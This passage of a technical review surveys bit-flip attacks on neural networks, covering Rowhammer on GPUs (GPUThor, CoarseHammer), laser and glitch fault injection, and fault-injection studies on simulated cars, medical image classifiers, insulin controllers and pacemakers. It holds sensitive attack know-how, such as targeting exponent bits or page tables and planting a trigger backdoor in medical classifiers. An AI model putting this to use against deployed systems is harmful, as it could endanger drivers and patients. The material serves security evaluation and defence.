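| Attack | Flips per GB | Settings it can overcome | Main result |
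|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | Neither ECC nor IOMMU tested | Five image networks below 1% accuracy |
| GeForge (2026) | 18 | None | Control of the computer |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | IOMMU | Control of the computer, networks at 0% accuracy |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 | None | Control of the computer |
| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 | ECC and IOMMU | Control of the computer |

The flip rate on this model of card rose about 7,000-fold in a little over a year, although the hardware had not changed. The time needed to take over a computer with ECC off fell from almost 22 hours to about one minute.

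Lin and colleagues hammered four memory banks of an A6000 with ECC on, causing 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct, and one that it miscorrected. That error had three wrong bits in one word. The card treated it as a single-bit error, flipped a fourth bit and continued running. The card appears to use 8 check bits for every 128 bits of data rather than the more common 8 for every 64, which makes it more likely that several flips share a word.

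Either kind of error could break the isolation between programs. The missed error let the researchers take control of the computer even with the IOMMU on. They could also exploit some of the detected errors, because the GPU keeps running programs for up to 10 milliseconds after it detects one. Preparation took four days and the final stage less than two minutes. Causing only disruption is easier, since each detected error stops every program on the GPU until someone resets it. The researchers could cause about one such error an hour.

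The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* claims that the attack gives full control on four cards with ECC enabled. The paper demonstrates this only on the A6000. The researchers tested the other three, an A4000, an A4500 and an A5000, with ECC off because the cloud provider that owned them does not let customers turn it on. They then counted the flips that ECC could not have corrected. The A5000 looks the most vulnerable, with 306 double errors and two triple errors, so the attack would probably work on it with ECC on, though nobody has shown this.

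ECC still helps a great deal against direct attacks on weights. The researchers found 57,247 flips in four banks of the A6000 with ECC off, and only 95 uncorrected errors with it on. ECC failed to detect just one of those 95, so only that one could have left a model running with a wrong weight, and it would also have had to hit a weight that matters. An attacker trying to alter a model on such a card would do better to target the page table, where one suitable error gives access to all the weights.

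The researchers told NVIDIA about GPUThor on 29 April 2026, and The Next Web dates the company's security notice to 21 August. A bulletin from OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, says the notice covers NVIDIA's GPU and SoC products. An SoC, or system on a chip, combines a processor, GPU and other units on one piece of silicon. Carmakers build driving computers around such chips, but their inclusion in the notice does not mean that anyone has made GPUThor work on one.

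### CoarseHammer

An attacker without control of the page table still has to get the right bits stored in weak memory cells. Abumandour and colleagues reduced this problem with CoarseHammer, the attack on biases and other high-precision parameters. In six image and speech networks, flipping a bit in the median group of 32-bit biases caused an average squared change in the output scores 65 to 12,000 times as large as flipping one in the median group of 8-bit weights. The attacker can therefore accept a flip in any bit of these parameters and doesn't need the weights or any test data, but must know the network's structure and run a program on the same processor.

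A calculation in the paper shows how much this helps. An operating system hands out memory in pages of 4 KiB, so an attacker who has searched 1 GiB has m = 262,144 pages to choose from. Suppose the memory is very good, and the chance p that any given bit can be flipped is one in a hundred million. To flip one exact bit, the attacker needs a page with a weak cell at exactly that position. The chance of finding at least one is

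1 − (1 − p)^m ≈ 262,144 × 0.00000001 ≈ 0.0026

If the attacker will accept a flip in any of k bits on the page, each page offers k chances instead of one, and the formula becomes

1 − (1 − p)^(m × k)

The paper gives a probability of 0.948 for the least favourable of six networks, which corresponds to k of about 1,130 bits, or 35 biases of 32 bits each on an average target page. The probability is higher for the other five networks, up to almost exactly 1.

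These are the chances of causing at least one flip, and one flip may not be enough to ruin the network. Abumandour and colleagues therefore also ran the attack on simulated memory of this quality. It reduced accuracy to chance in up to 84% of runs, depending on the network, while three earlier attacks never did.

Most real memory is much more vulnerable than in this example. Abumandour and colleagues cite measurements of 40 DDR4 modules that had between 0.11 and 2,065 flippable bits per million, with a median of 33. At the median, the first formula gives a probability above 0.999 even for one exact bit, so an attacker who needs only one flip gains little from CoarseHammer. CoarseHammer's advantage is much larger when an attack needs many flips. For 28 exact bits, the average for one small network, the same model gives a chance of about 1 in 10¹⁶ on the median module. DeepHammer avoided this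 problem by choosing bits that the memory could flip, but this required knowing the weights.

The researchers then ran the whole attack on a desktop with an Intel Coffee Lake processor, current software and memory with a built-in defence against Rowhammer. The table shows median accuracy after attacks that used 16 prepared pages. Chance here means the accuracy of always giving the most common answer in the test set.

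| Network and task | Accuracy before | After | Chance | Average flips landed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8, CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 10.5% | 11.2% | 2.7 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 95.9% | 9.3% | 11.2% | 11.7 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 21.6% | 11.2% | 9.7 |
| MobileNetV1, spotting people in images | 85.4% | 52.8% | 50% | 3.9 |
| DS-CNN, spoken commands | 92.0% | 9.9% | 9.6% | 2.8 |
| Four language models, exam questions | 56.5–63.3% | 25.0% | 25% | 64–67 |

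The result for MobileNetV1 is the most relevant to a small camera device. The attack left this 211,000-parameter network almost unable to tell whether a picture contained a person. This failure would be serious in a car, though a driving system uses more than one image.

Network size again mattered. With only four prepared pages, ResNet8 and DS-CNN received a flip in fewer than half of attempts, because their biases take up little of each page. Preparing more pages raised this to at least 83%, so a small network delays the attacker but provides little protection. With 16 prepared pages, stray flips crashed the victim's program in fewer than 3% of attempts on the image and speech networks.

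Software updates are less of an obstacle to CoarseHammer than they were to DeepHammer. An update that retrains the network changes the weights, so a list of bits chosen for the old weights may no longer work. Retraining leaves the size and number format of the biases unchanged, so a CoarseHammer attacker can keep the same targets. Abumandour and colleagues simulated the attack on six networks that kept training, which changed up to 40% of the 8-bit weights. Four of the networks collapsed in every run. CoarseHammer requires the biases to be in DRAM, so it doesn't work against an accelerator that keeps them in on-chip memory.

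### Lasers, electromagnetic pulses and voltage glitches

Rowhammer does not work against a microcontroller that reads its weights from flash and runs only the manufacturer's software. An attacker who has the device can instead shine a laser on the chip, place a small coil above it and send an electromagnetic pulse through the circuits, or briefly disturb the supply voltage (a glitch). All three methods can make the processor read a wrong value or skip an instruction.

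Laser, electromagnetic and voltage fault injection differ mainly in precision. A laser can target a particular part of a memory, but the attacker has to open the packaging and needs an expensive optical bench. An electromagnetic coil often works through closed packaging but affects a wider area. Voltage glitching needs the cheapest equipment, but it disturbs everything on the same supply line, so the attacker controls its effect mostly through timing.

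Dumont and colleagues' 2023 laser experiment on microcontroller flash memory is the clearest evidence that a bit-flip attack on a neural network can work on real hardware. The researchers knew the model and had to time every laser pulse to the program's reads from memory, which would be extremely difficult with a device in use.

These results don't carry over to electromagnetic pulses or voltage glitches, because the attack depended on hitting particular bits. A less precise method would change weights roughly at random, and 100 random bit flips barely affected an 8-bit ResNet-18. The program that uses the weights is probably a better target for such methods, because skipping an instruction, as in the earlier laser attack on activation functions, requires good timing more than precise aim. The accuracy a network loses under each method has to be measured on the embedded chip that runs it.

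A glitch at start-up could also have a lasting effect. If it makes the processor skip the signature check, the device may accept a model file that the attacker has altered. The attacker would then need the glitching equipment only once, provided that they disable the check permanently or the device does not repeat it at every start. They could also replace the whole network this way, which is far more useful to them than corrupting a few weights.

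Moving the weights into the accelerator's own memory would stop CoarseHammer but not every kind of fault. Abumandour and colleagues cite work that disturbed on-chip memory with a laser. They also cite an attack on a shared FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can configure, in which one user caused faults in another's neural network without touching the hardware. A car or an insulin pump rarely lets outsiders configure part of such a chip, so this attack matters more to cloud services.

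### From these machines to vehicles and medical devices

The experiments show that the faults are physically possible, but each relied on a particular type of memory and a particular kind of access. The table compares these conditions with those in typical products. Individual products differ, so a manufacturer would have to check its own design.

| Product | Memory that usually holds the weights | Other people's programs on the machine | Closest experiment |
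|---|---|---|---|
| Driving computer | LPDDR, the low-power DRAM also found in phones | Normally none | Rowhammer on phones and embedded systems |
| Hospital imaging server | Main memory and GDDR or HBM on a GPU | Often applications from several suppliers | GPUHammer to GPUThor |
| Phone that runs a dosing algorithm | LPDDR | Any app the user installs | Rowhammer on phones |
| Pump or implant microcontroller | Flash or memory on the chip | None | Laser attack on flash |

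Imaging servers are the most similar to the tested machines. Some contain workstation cards of the same family as the A6000, and a hospital may run several suppliers' diagnostic programs on one GPU. An attacker who took over the least secure of these programs would have the access that GPUBreach and GPUThor assume, and could then alter another supplier's diagnostic model or crash the GPU every hour. A server with an HBM card such as the A100 is a harder target, and Lin and colleagues note in the GPUBreach paper that nobody has yet demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on such a GPU. But they also mention laboratory tests in which bits in HBM2 memory flipped, and after what happened to the A6000, the absence of flips on the A100 in 2025 is weak reassurance.

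In cars, gaining access to the system is a bigger obstacle for an attacker than the memory itself. Researchers have caused bit flips in several generations of LPDDR memory, and the GPUHammer paper cites tests in which LPDDR4 needed about 4,800 accesses to a row before a bit flipped, compared with 10,000 for DDR4 and 139,000 for older DDR3. How easily bits flip also depends on temperature, and a car's electronics get much hotter and colder than a desktop in a laboratory. A manufacturer therefore can't rely on a test of the same memory chip at room temperature.

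A driving computer doesn't normally run untrusted programs. To use Rowhammer, an attacker would first have to break into some software on the computer, perhaps through its network connection or an entertainment system on the same chip. If that software has full control of the computer, the attacker can write to the model's memory directly and doesn't need Rowhammer. Rowhammer is useful only to an attacker who controls a program with limited rights, and how useful depends on what else the carmaker runs on the same memory.

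GPUThor's crashes would also matter in a car. If a driving computer's accelerator behaved like the A6000, it would keep running for at most 10 milliseconds after a detected error and then stop. At 20 frames a second, frames are 50 milliseconds apart, so the network would produce at most one output from corrupted data. The car would then have no working network until the accelerator restarted, and its safety would depend on the driver or a backup system.

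A phone that calculates insulin doses is in some ways a better target for Rowhammer than the car, because its owner installs other companies' apps. Lin and colleagues describe earlier Rowhammer attacks on phones, including one that used the phone's built-in GPU, but neither DeepHammer nor CoarseHammer ran on a phone. The earlier attacks aimed to take control of the phone, which would let an attacker change the dosing program, its settings or the glucose readings as easily as the weights.

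An attacker cannot run a program alongside the device's own software on a pump or implant that has its own microcontroller. Of the experiments described here, only the laser attack resembles this case, and the attacker would need the device on a bench. A laser cannot reach a pacemaker inside a patient, so it is useful mainly for studying another unit of the same model or extracting that unit's software. To harm the patient, the attacker would still need a way to change the implanted device, such as through its wireless link or a tampered update.

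## What corrupted weights do to a simulated car

A wrong weight in the memory of a car's driving computer may affect the car much less or much more than it affects a benchmark score, because the network's output changes the images the camera captures next. Researchers therefore use closed-loop simulation, where the model's outputs steer a simulated vehicle whose response feeds back to the model. Much of this work runs in CARLA, an open-source simulator that generates camera images of virtual roads and records collisions and lane crossings.

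### How driving absorbs or amplifies an error

A simplified lane-keeping system shows both effects. Let e be the car's distance from the centre of the lane and r the distance that the network reports. On each frame, the control software steers the car back by a fraction k of the reported distance:

next e = e − k × r

A healthy network reports r = e, and the car returns to the centre. If a fault adds a constant 30 cm to the report, the car drifts until it is 30 cm to the other side, where the report reads zero, and stays there. In a lane of normal width this is probably harmless. If a fault instead reverses the sign, so that r = −e, each correction pushes the car further out:

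next e = (1 + k) × e

With k = 0.05 and 20 frames a second, the car's distance from the centre grows by a factor of about 2.7 every second. A car that starts 10 cm off centre is nearly 1.9 metres off after three seconds.

Accuracy on recorded footage would rank these two faults in the wrong order, because the footage comes mostly from cars that a competent driver kept near the centre of the lane. If the typical offset in it is 10 cm, the network with the reversed sign is wrong by 20 cm and the one with the constant error by 30 cm. The network with the reversed sign therefore scores better, even though it drives the car off the road.

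A real system has more parts that can reduce or worsen the effects of a corrupted weight. The planner smooths the path, and the steering limit slows the car's response. The corrupted weight affects every frame but may have little influence until the car reaches a bend or a slower vehicle.

### From faulty sensors to faulty weights

Researchers injected faults into driving software for years before they focused on stored weights. Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018), in *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, corrupted openpilot's sensor data and chose the triggers to reach more unsafe situations. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a tool that uses the car's stopping distance to predict which combinations of fault and traffic situation are most likely to be unsafe. They report that it sped up testing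 3,690-fold. Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System*, attacked the control side of a widely used driver-assistance system.

*Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software* (Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues, 2024) then tested the effects of corrupted weights on openpilot and Learning by Cheating (LBC), a research system that drives without human supervision. LBC's network outputs five points on the road ahead, and a simple controller steers the car along them.

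There are too many possible faults to test them all. openpilot's network had 5.8 million weights in its convolution layers, stored as 32-bit floats. Each weight contains 496 pairs of bits, so across the network there are about 2.9 billion ways to flip two bits in the same weight. (The paper lists 5.77 billion because it counts every pair twice.) At one minute per simulated drive, testing them all would take about 5,500 years. Apollo, the driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, has nearly 13 times as many convolution weights, according to Schmedding, Yang and colleagues in *Aspis*.

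Schmedding and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which weights to corrupt. One was to pick 1,000 at random. The other ranked all weights by an estimate of their importance,

importance = (g × w)²

where w is the weight and g is the gradient of the network's error for that weight. The product g × w approximates how much the error would change if the weight became zero. They computed this from real driving footage and then corrupted the top 500 or the top 50 weights.

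The researchers wrote each corrupted weight into the model file before the drive. Every drive by a given system used the same curved road, cloudy weather and starting position. They recorded a hazard when the car followed another vehicle too closely while going faster than it, or left its lane by more than a small margin at speed. An accident was a collision with the car ahead, a roadside object or a vehicle in the next lane. The LBC tests had no car ahead.

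| System | Corrupted weight | Hazard | Accident | Control returned to driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| openpilot | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| openpilot | Random | 2.6% | 0.1% | 21.4% |
| openpilot | One of the top 500 | 10.8% | 0.3% | 21.0% |
| openpilot | One of the top 50 | 22.7% | 0.5% | 18.3% |
| LBC | None | 0% | 0% | No driver |
| LBC | Random | 5.9% | 5.9% | No driver |
| LBC | One of the top 500 | 12% | 12% | No driver |
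| LBC | One of the top 50 | 14% | 14% | No driver |

Corrupting weights chosen for their importance produced almost nine times as many hazards in openpilot as corrupting randomly chosen ones, and more than twice as many in LBC. About one in 17 random faults still made LBC crash. The openpilot accidents are too few to compare, since an accident rate of 0.1% over 1,000 drives is a single crash.

Many faults had no effect at first but caused hazards later. Corrupting openpilot's top-ranked weights caused hazards only after 15 seconds, and more often towards the 50-second mark, although the corruption was present from the start. LBC has separate final layers for left turns, right turns, driving straight on and following a lane, so a fault in the left-turn layers has no effect until the car has to turn left. In one such test the network placed four of its five points correctly, but the controller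 fitted a curve through all five, and the car turned too wide and hit a wall. A score averaged over the points, or over a dataset with few left turns, could easily have made this network look acceptable.

The researchers flipped two bits because standard ECC can detect a double error but not correct it. *Aspis* points out that the program normally stops when this happens, but the simulated car kept driving with the wrong weight. The test therefore represents a car that has no ECC, or ignores its warning, better than one whose ECC works as intended. Without ECC, single flips also go uncorrected, and these can be worse. When Schmedding and colleagues varied the number of flips in LBC, a single flip in the exponent caused the most hazards, followed by three flips, two flips and a single flip in the fraction.

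This order makes sense if the damage depends less on how many bits flip than on whether one of them is in the exponent. Three random flips in a 32-bit weight have a 59% chance of hitting at least one exponent bit, and two have a 44% chance.

### Two chosen bits at a chosen moment

Zhao and colleagues studied how much more harm they could cause by choosing exactly which bits to corrupt and when. Their framework, STAFI, ran openpilot in CARLA and produced far more accidents than the earlier study. However, they withdrew the paper on 20 April 2026, 13 days after submitting it, because problems in the fault-injection protocol and the timing analysis might affect its validity. These problems affect both of the paper's main ideas, so its numbers are provisional at best. The design is still worth understanding, and some of the results can be checked against Schmedding and colleagues, although one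 researcher was on both teams.

The main experiment used four traffic scenarios and five types of fault, with 20 runs of each combination, 400 in total. Each type of fault was meant to cause a specific mistake, such as accelerating or steering left. The search for bits to flip started from the same importance ranking and kept the top 100 weights. It was then much like the 2019 search by Rakin and colleagues, except that it looked for the flips that pushed the network's output furthest towards the intended mistake. Most of the chosen flips were in exponent and sign bits.

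STAFI corrupted the weights only once the state of the car and the traffic around it had already made the situation risky, because the effect of a fault depends on when it happens. An unwanted burst of acceleration may do nothing on an empty road but can cause a collision close behind another car.

Two bit flips in random weights, at random times, led to an unsafe following distance in only 0.5% of runs. The table shows the results for chosen bits. Each row for a single fault type covers 80 runs, with the faults injected at chosen moments.

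| Intended mistake | Unsafe following distance | Lane departure | Hit the car ahead | Hit something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 60.0% | 32.5% | 43.75% | 0% |
| Steer left | 33.75% | 85.0% | 12.5% | 85.0% |
| Steer right | 15.0% | 100% | 0% | 87.5% |
| Accelerate and steer left | 50.0% | 87.5% | 41.25% | 57.5% |
| Accelerate and steer right | 52.5% | 75.0% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| All five, chosen moment | 42.25% | 76.0% | 24.5% | 61.0% |
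| All five, random moment | 31.0% | 68.0% | 21.5% | 59.0% |

Steering faults were the most dangerous and caused hazards the fastest. Steer-right faults put the car in a hazardous position after 1.3 seconds on average. This is plausible because a car in its lane has about a metre of space on either side but usually tens of metres to the vehicle ahead.

The last two rows suggest that nearly all of the effect came from the choice of bits rather than the choice of moment. A run ended as soon as the car hit something, so the two accident columns add up to the share of runs that crashed, which was 80.5% with random moments and 85.5% with chosen ones. One reason for the small difference is that the random moments fell between 20 and 40 seconds into the run, when the car was already moving fast and getting closer to the vehicle ahead. Choosing the moment might matter more in ordinary traffic, where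 most minutes are uneventful.

A smaller experiment used openpilot 0.10.3, which has a redesigned network and stores its weights as 16-bit floats. In two scenarios, each repeated 20 times, faults meant to cause acceleration led to an unsafe following distance in 35% of runs, a lane departure in 50% and a collision with the car ahead in 27.5%. Flips chosen by the importance ranking alone caused one lane departure in 40 runs. The newer design does not seem to be immune, but the experiment did not include steering faults, which had been the worst in the older version.

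### The claim of 29.56 times more hazards

According to its abstract, STAFI "uncovers 29.56x more hazard-inducing critical faults than the strongest baseline". The number appears to come from adding STAFI's two hazard rates, 42.25% and 76%, and dividing the total, 118.25%, by the same sum for the strongest baseline, 4.00%. So it counts hazards in simulated drives, not distinct dangerous bits. Runs with both kinds of hazard count twice, and there were at least 73 of these, because the 400 runs produced 473 hazards.

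The multiple is also unstable because the baseline is only 16 hazards, or 4% of 400 runs. The simulated car left its lane in 1% of runs even with no fault, and subtracting that one percentage point from both sums would raise the multiple to 39. Using chosen bits at random moments as the baseline would lower it to about 25. A better summary is that the strongest baseline produced few hazards, while STAFI produced a hazard in at least three-quarters of its runs.

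A more serious problem is that the baselines flipped only sign bits, which changes a weight far less than flipping the top exponent bit can. STAFI's search could flip exponent bits and mostly did, so the comparison combines the effects of a better search and a more powerful kind of flip. A baseline that flipped random exponent bits would have separated these effects.

This probably also explains a contradiction between the papers. Zhao and colleagues found that faults chosen by importance ranking were hardly more dangerous than no fault, and concluded that gradient-based rankings miss the faults that matter for safety. In the 2024 study, faults chosen by the same kind of ranking led to hazards in 22.7% of drives. That study did not restrict its bit flips to the sign bit, and its faults lasted for the whole drive. The ranking estimates the effect of removing a weight, which is a poor guide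 to the effect of making it enormous. The ranking helps to find an important weight, but the choice of bit needs a separate test.

### Drivers, brakes and steering limits

The two studies differ most in their accident rates. About 86% of STAFI's runs with faults injected at chosen moments ended in a crash, compared with at most 0.5% of openpilot drives in the 2024 study. STAFI's stronger faults explain some of this gap, but openpilot's reliance on a driver also explains much of it. When openpilot's checks detect a problem, they alert the driver and return control. Schmedding and colleagues recorded these events and credited them with preventing most accidents. No human took part, so the low accident rate holds only if a driver would respond in time. LBC has no such checks and no driver to take over, and every hazard it met became an accident.

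The checks also worked best on the least dangerous faults. The most common alert appeared when model predictive control, the algorithm that planned the car's path, could not find a workable solution. It appeared in 19.8% of drives with a random fault but only 4.0% of those with a fault in one of the top 50 weights. Faults in important weights more often produced a wrong path that the planner could still follow. Openpilot's developer has since removed this algorithm from steering, so newer versions may have lost an accidental safeguard.

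Zhao and colleagues report hazards, accidents and the time to each, but no driver takeovers, so their accident rates are best read as what happens if nobody intervenes. They write that the faults could weaken openpilot's own safety mechanisms, so that warnings came late or not at all. When the bits and timing were deliberately chosen, hazards came an average of 3.6 seconds after the fault and accidents an average of 5.1 seconds after it. A driver with both hands on the wheel might recover the car in that second and a half between hazard and accident, but a driver looking at a phone probably would not.

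openpilot's limit on steering would not have prevented these hazards by itself. It still lets the car cross the metre or so of space beside it in 0.9 seconds, which is less than the 1.3 seconds that steer-right faults took to cause a hazard.

Many cars also have automatic emergency braking that works separately from the driving assistant. The 2024 study did not simulate it, and STAFI does not mention it in its results. Emergency braking could have prevented some of the collisions with the car ahead, which were the main danger of the acceleration faults. It would have helped much less when a car steered into the next lane.

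### Tests on other driving systems

More recent work with a different network and simulator supports directed testing. In *Early Reliability Assessment of AI-based Automotive Systems*, Hegde, Selvaraj and colleagues (2026) tested lane centring and emergency lane keeping, both of which used the YoloP perception network. They first injected faults into the network on its own to find its most sensitive layers, then injected faults into only those layers with the car in the loop. The roads were straight, winding or blocked by an obstacle, each by day, at night and in rain.

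The method took up to 43 times less computation than testing every fault and was better than statistical sampling at finding the most critical ones. The results depended heavily on the road and traffic, and some faults moved the car far enough sideways to be dangerous. Hegde and colleagues also repeated tests with real hardware connected to the simulated car, and the results closely matched the behaviour of the real system. Neither of the openpilot studies reports such a check.

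Hegde and colleagues criticise tools such as CARLA and openpilot for oversimplifying how vehicles move. This matters for the accident figures above because a real car's tyres, suspension and steering take time to respond, which could delay a lane departure or make it harder to recover from. The simulations are better evidence that a fault can push a car out of its lane than of how many seconds it takes.

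*FaultGene* (2026) describes another test system with real hardware in the loop, but it flips bits in the registers of the CPU and GPU. A register holds a value only briefly, so these faults resemble an error in a calculation more than a corrupted weight.

### Random and directed testing

Directed tests found more danger than random ones in all of these comparisons, by a factor ranging from about two in LBC to almost nine in openpilot, or nearly 30 if STAFI's doubtful figure is right. The gap grows when the search is better, but also when the random tests use weaker bit flips.

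An engineer who needs a failure rate for random hardware faults should multiply the rate of uncorrected memory faults by about 2.6%, the share of random faults that led to a hazard. With 1,000 drives, that figure is uncertain by about one percentage point in either direction. Using the 22.7% from the top 50 weights would exaggerate the risk almost ninefold, because particle strikes hit weights at random and only about one in 116,000 strikes on openpilot's convolution weights would hit one of those 50.

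Results from random faults are misleading about the risk from an attacker, who can choose which faults to inject. In the 1,000 openpilot drives with random faults, the car never hit the vehicle ahead. By the statistical rule of three, that result is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to 0.3%. At that rate, more than eight million of the 2.9 billion possible double flips could cause such a collision. An attacker with a copy of the model needs to find only one that they can produce.

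Running more random tests does not help much, because simulated drives take too long. *TreeFI* (2026), which studies small image classifiers rather than cars, reports that a statistical test of the weights in ResNet8 needed 753,050 injections. This took under 15 hours because each test only had to classify images. The same number of one-minute drives would take 523 days. TreeFI's own method used 79,426 injections, which would still take 55 days of driving for each combination of road, weather condition and software version.

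A directed search that finds nothing is also weak evidence of safety, because it tests only the weights it ranks highest. If the STAFI team had stopped after flipping the signs of openpilot's most important weights, they would have concluded that the system was nearly immune.

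## What is known about corrupted models in medical devices

The car simulations traced a wrong weight through to a crash, but no published study seems to have traced one to its effect on a patient, even a simulated one. Tests of altered weights in medical models mostly cover image classifiers and measure only accuracy. Researchers have injected faults into insulin controllers with a simulated patient in the loop, but those controllers were not neural networks. Tests of altered weights are hard to find for networks that detect seizures or read heart recordings (ECGs). Security research on ECG networks mostly examines altered recordings rather than altered networks.

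### Medical image classifiers

Latibari, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *Hammering the Diagnosis*, tried to plant a backdoor in networks that classify medical images. Their main example was MobileViT, a small vision transformer that they trained on photographs of skin lesions. Flipping 20 bits in its last layer lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 86.8%. When they then put a small white square in the corner of every test image, the damaged network assigned 82.5% of the images to the class they had chosen. In an 8-bit version of the network, flips lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

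The paper presents this as a Rowhammer attack but reports no hammering, so its evidence covers only software edits. The 82.5% is also hard to interpret because the results don't include how often the undamaged network put images with a white square into the same class. OneFlip computed its trigger to suit the flipped weight, but Latibari and colleagues describe no step that matches the square to the 20 bits, so the square may have had much the same effect without the bit changes.

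On brain MRI scans, the flips alone reduced accuracy from 98.9% to 76.2%, which a hospital would probably notice. On chest X-rays, the flips alone reduced it by less than 0.1 percentage points, and accuracy fell to 13.9% only when the square was present. The X-ray attack would be much harder to notice, if the square's effect did depend on the flips.

In a later paper, *Is Mamba Reliable for Medical Imaging?*, the same group (Latibari, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tested MedMamba, a newer type of network that processes an image as a sequence. They flipped random bits in its weights and measured its accuracy on ten public sets of low-resolution medical images. The table shows results for four of the sets.

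| Images | Undamaged | 1 flip | 4 flips | 16 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 97.6% | 93.3% | 79.6% | 28.4% |
| Tissue slides | 89.7% | 81.7% | 72.3% | 32.3% |
| Chest X-rays (pneumonia) | 93.3% | 90.1% | 87.1% | 59.9% |
| Breast ultrasound | 88.5% | 87.1% | 85.5% | 54.5% |

These losses are far larger than random flips caused in the 8-bit ResNet-18. The figures are averages over repeated trials, and they probably combine two very different outcomes. If a harmful flip makes the network lose about 80 points on tissue slides, an average loss of 8 points could mean that one trial in ten lost 80 points and the other nine lost nothing. A hospital's tool would then either work normally or be useless, rather than become slightly worse.

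A collapse rate of one in ten is still higher than the top exponent bit would explain, since that bit is only one of 32. The flips may have favoured the exponent, because the test procedure can restrict them to a chosen part of each number and the paper doesn't state which part the random tests used. When the researchers tried many random candidates and kept the worst, a single exponent flip reduced accuracy on blood cells to 9.1%.

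Hospitals also use networks that outline organs or tumours, often with a design called U-Net. In the closest test of such networks, *Machine Learning in Space* (2024) injected 19,800 single random bit flips into three U-Nets meant for spacecraft, and most had a negligible effect. Flips in exponent bits did the most damage in the network's outer layers, near the input and output.

### Insulin controllers

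The tests on insulin controllers are better designed, because a simulated patient responds to each dose. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) connected OpenAPS, an open-source dosing program, to models of ten adults with type 1 diabetes. It also tested a second controller on ten simulated patients from another simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts for testing before clinical trials. Each run covered about 12 hours without meals or exercise, like a night's sleep, and the controller chose a dose every five minutes.

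In each run, the researchers changed one value inside the controller, such as the glucose reading or the insulin rate, for a limited time. They set it to zero or to its highest or lowest allowed value, froze it, or added or subtracted an amount. The values stayed within their permitted ranges, so a simple range check would have missed the faults.

Of 8,820 runs with OpenAPS, 33.9% became hazardous, meaning the risk of very low or very high blood sugar passed a set threshold and was still rising. About 7% of these runs were already hazardous before the fault began, so the controller could also produce hazards without a fault. On average, the hazard came about three hours after the fault. In 13.8% of the hazardous cases, blood sugar fell below 40 mg/dL, low enough to leave a person unable to function.

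Hazards occurred in 6.7% of runs for one patient and 92.4% for another. Faults that raised the insulin rate to its maximum were among the worst, because the insulin keeps working after the fault has ended. The controller could make up the shortfall after a fault that reduced the dose.

The study's main aim was to develop a monitor that checks each dose before the pump delivers it. The monitor has 12 rules, with thresholds that the researchers fitted to each patient. One rule forbids cutting insulin when blood sugar is above target and rising while the insulin still active in the body is low and falling. The monitor gave about two hours' warning on average. It prevented 54% of the hazards and caused eight new ones through false alarms, while a monitor using model predictive control prevented 4.3% and caused 123. Even with two hours' warning, a pump can only stop delivering insulin, not remove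 what it has already delivered.

*KnowSafe* (2023) continued the work on correcting unsafe doses, using 17,640 simulated runs, or about 25 years of patient time. It again injected faults by changing the controller's variables.

A monitor of this kind should also work with a neural network, because it uses only sensor readings and doses, regardless of what caused a bad dose. The hazard rates may not carry over, because Zhou and colleagues ended each fault after a set time, while a wrong weight stays until the device reloads the model. A wrong weight may also have no effect at most blood sugar levels and a large effect at a few. The monitor needs protection too, since its thresholds are stored numbers that can also be corrupted.

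### Limits on a pacemaker's commands

Ohemeng and Sheldon (2026), in *Resilient Control Under Side-Channel Compromise for IoMT Devices*, also check the command and not the program that produced it. In their simulation, an attacker steals a device's credentials and sends a correctly signed order to pace the heart at 300 beats per minute. A filter replaces the order with the nearest one that satisfies

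0.8(u − 75) ≤ 0.8(x − 75) + 0.8(140 − x)

where u is the pacing command and x is the patient's heart rate. The filter reduced the command to 140. But x cancels out on the right-hand side, which leaves u ≤ 140, so with these settings the filter is simply a fixed upper limit.

A fixed limit would work just as well against a corrupted model as against a stolen password. It would not stop a command to pace too slowly or not at all, which could kill a patient who depends on the pacemaker.

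The same design includes a neural network that cleans up a disturbed ECG and another that classifies it. Classification accuracy stayed above 90% under three simulated signal disturbances, such as a third of a second of missing signal. The researchers did not disturb the weights. One passage of the paper describes the pacing limit as switching on once the classifier detects an anomaly, but another describes it as running at every step. If the limit depends on the classifier, a few bad weights in the classifier could leave the limit switched off.

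### How a wrong output reaches the patient

The same loss of accuracy can cause anything from a nuisance to an emergency, depending on what happens in each product between the network's output and the patient.

| Product | Where the model runs | Who could reach it | First effect of a wrong output | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop insulin system | Pump or phone | The user, anyone who handles the device, other apps on the phone | A wrong dose within five minutes | The user or family |
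| Imaging triage tool | Hospital server or supplier's cloud | IT staff, the supplier, other programs on the server | An urgent scan waits its turn | The radiologist, when they open the scan |
| Wearable heart monitor | Patch, watch or phone | The wearer, a repairer or reseller, other apps on the phone | No alarm | Possibly nobody |

**Insulin dosing.** No clinician sees a dose before the pump delivers it, and a doctor may not look at the records until the next appointment. Feedback corrects some errors, as in the lane-keeping example. If doses are slightly too high, blood sugar falls and the network gives less insulin. A fault that stops the network from responding to falling blood sugar prevents this correction. An alarm that relies only on the glucose sensor would still sound, but a sleeping user would have to wake up and eat.

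Imaging triage software moves suspicious scans to the front of a radiologist's queue. If it misses a brain haemorrhage, the radiologist still reads the scan, but later. For example, if radiologists open flagged scans within 10 minutes and others within two hours, the patient could wait two hours instead of 10 minutes, which can matter a great deal in a haemorrhage. A tool that clears scans without any human reading them lacks this safeguard.

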